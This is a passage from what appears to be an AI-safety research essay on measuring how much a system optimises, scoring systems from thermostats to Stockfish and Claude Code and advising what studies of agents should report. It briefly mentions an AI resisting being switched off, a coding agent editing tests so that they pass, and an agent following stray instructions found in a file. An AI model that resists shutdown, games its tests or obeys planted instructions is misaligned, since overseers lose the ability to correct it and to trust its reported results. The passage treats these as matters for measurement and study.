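We could combine the criteria by adding the bits, but we would have to decide how much weight to give each kind. The program scores 1.6 bits for selection, because its search picks one move out of three, and nothing for steering the game. The thermostat scores nothing for selection and 5 bits for steering the room's temperature. The program comes first only if a bit of selection counts for more than about three times as much as a bit of steering. If we compare the thermostat with an unheated room, where the chance of a wanted temperature was 1/8, its score falls to 3 bits, and a bit of selection has to count for only about twice as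 much.

### The test cases on five criteria

The same conflict appears when we judge all eight test cases by the criteria that researchers have proposed. Most entries in the table are rough judgements. Those marked (b) depend on the baseline, and those marked (s) depend on the system's boundary.

| System | Improbable outcome | Robustness | Internal search | Retargetability | Usefulness of a goal description |
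|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | High (b) | Very low | None | Very low | Low |
| Liver | High (b) | High for blood, none for income (s) | None | Low | Fair for blood, poor for income |
| Ball in a valley | High or zero (b) | Low | None | Very low | Low |
| Thermostat | Fair (b) | Fair (s) | None | High | Borderline |
| Tree | High (b) | High | None | Low | Fair |
| Lookup table for the counter game | High (b) | Low or high, depending on the opponent (s) | None during play (s) | Low | High |
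| Stockfish | High (b) | High (s) | Yes | High within chess | High |
| Claude Code | Varies with the task (b) | Varies with the task (s) | Unclear in the network, visible in some written reasoning (s) | High (s) | Often high for the task, unclear for lasting goals |

The ball's resting place is improbable if the baseline is a random point in the valley, but not if the baseline is where gravity would take any ball. Whether the lookup table counts as searching depends on where the system's boundary is drawn, because the system might include the program that filled in the table. Similarly, the thermostat may recover from faulty wiring if the system includes someone who repairs it.

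Some comparisons don't depend on how we weight the columns. Stockfish does at least as well as the bottle cap on every criterion and much better on most, so it ranks higher under any positive weights. For other pairs, the ranking depends on the weights. The tree is more robust than the thermostat, but the thermostat is easier to retarget. The bottle cap's outcome is more improbable than the thermostat's (about 10 bits versus 5 in the earlier examples), but the thermostat is more robust.

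Sometimes a single fact raises one entry and lowers another. The reply in *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?* counts it against raw language models that a different prompt makes them do something radically different, but this could also be evidence of retargetability. For Claude Code, the verdict depends on whether the prompt is part of the system. If it is, a new prompt changes the system slightly and gives it a new target. If it isn't, the same system pursues whatever target its surroundings supply, and following a stray instruction in a file might count as failing to withstand a disturbance.

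Policies and cognitive processes raise a different difficulty, because they aren't weaker kinds of agent. A policy is a rule that an agent follows. We can say how rare a policy's results are, how well it copes with disturbance in a given environment, and how well a goal predicts it. But a policy alone doesn't determine how much internal search a system does or how easily the system can be retargeted, because a search and a lookup table can compute the same policy and differ greatly in both.

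A cognitive process can reach a very specific result without search. Ngo gave the example of a poet or mathematician who writes one line at a time, guided by intuition, without comparing whole poems or proofs. Suppose a model's chain of reasoning has ten steps, with four possible continuations at each, and only one complete sequence leads to the right answer. Reaching that answer scores 20 bits of optimisation relative to random choices, even if the model never compared two sequences. Ngo suggested calling this "design", a word that leaves open how the result came about.

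Each criterion has its own continuum, since a system can be more or less robust, search more or less, and be easier or harder to retarget. Ranking systems by how much they optimise overall requires weighting these criteria, and the best weights depend on the purpose of the ranking. Someone who wants to know whether an AI will resist being switched off should give a lot of weight to robustness, including robustness to attempts to stop it. Someone who wants to know whether it might invent a strategy absent from its training should give more weight to search and learning.

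### What a study should report

A study of an AI system can avoid much of this confusion by reporting the choices its conclusion depends on. Suppose a team finds that a coding agent repairs 80 out of 100 broken programs and calls the agent a strong optimiser.

The team should first say what the system includes. It may be the language model alone, or it may also include its tools, its notes and a person who restarts it when it gets stuck. If the person is part of the system, some of the robustness may come from them. In the discussion of his essay, Flint suggested that a person trying to get something done already forms an optimising system with their surroundings, and that a well-aligned AI should make that system faster or more robust without changing its target. The team could therefore compare programmers working with the agent to programmers working without it, and check whether they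 end up with the kind of program they set out to write.

The team should choose a specific target before the experiment. An agent that edits tests can get very different results if the target is "programs that pass the visible tests" rather than "programs that work". If some repairs are better than others, the team should report how good they were as well as how many succeeded. Similarly, Kosoy prefers utility functions to target sets because utility functions allow for a continuous range of outcomes.

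The baseline determines what the success rate means. If a simple script can repair 20 per cent of the programs, each successful repair scores about 2.3 bits. If the script can repair only 5 per cent, the same repair scores about 4.3 bits. An older model, or the same model without written reasoning, would also be a sensible baseline, but the score would then measure something different.

A team that claims an agent is robust should list the disturbances it tried, how severe they were, and which ones the agent failed to overcome. Deleting a file disturbs the environment, replacing a step in the written reasoning disturbs the cognitive process, and altering the network's internal activity disturbs the mechanism. An agent might recover from the first but not the others, and a single average would hide that difference, as it would with the ball and the robot.

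The same approach applies to training, where the system is the training run and its configuration includes the network's weights. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, proposes research into which summary variables describe a run, what attractors it has, and how disturbances push it towards or away from them. For example, a certain schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, might lead a model into a basin of harmful behaviour. Researchers would have to monitor the run itself to detect this, because testing the finished model can't show which other outcomes the run could have reached.

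Finally, the team should say what evidence it has about the agent's mechanism. The repair rate shows how well the agent performs, but not whether it compares possible repairs. The team has evidence of search if it finds internal predictions of how several repairs would turn out, and changing a prediction changes which repair the agent chooses. If the team has looked only at the agent's behaviour, it should leave open whether the agent searches.
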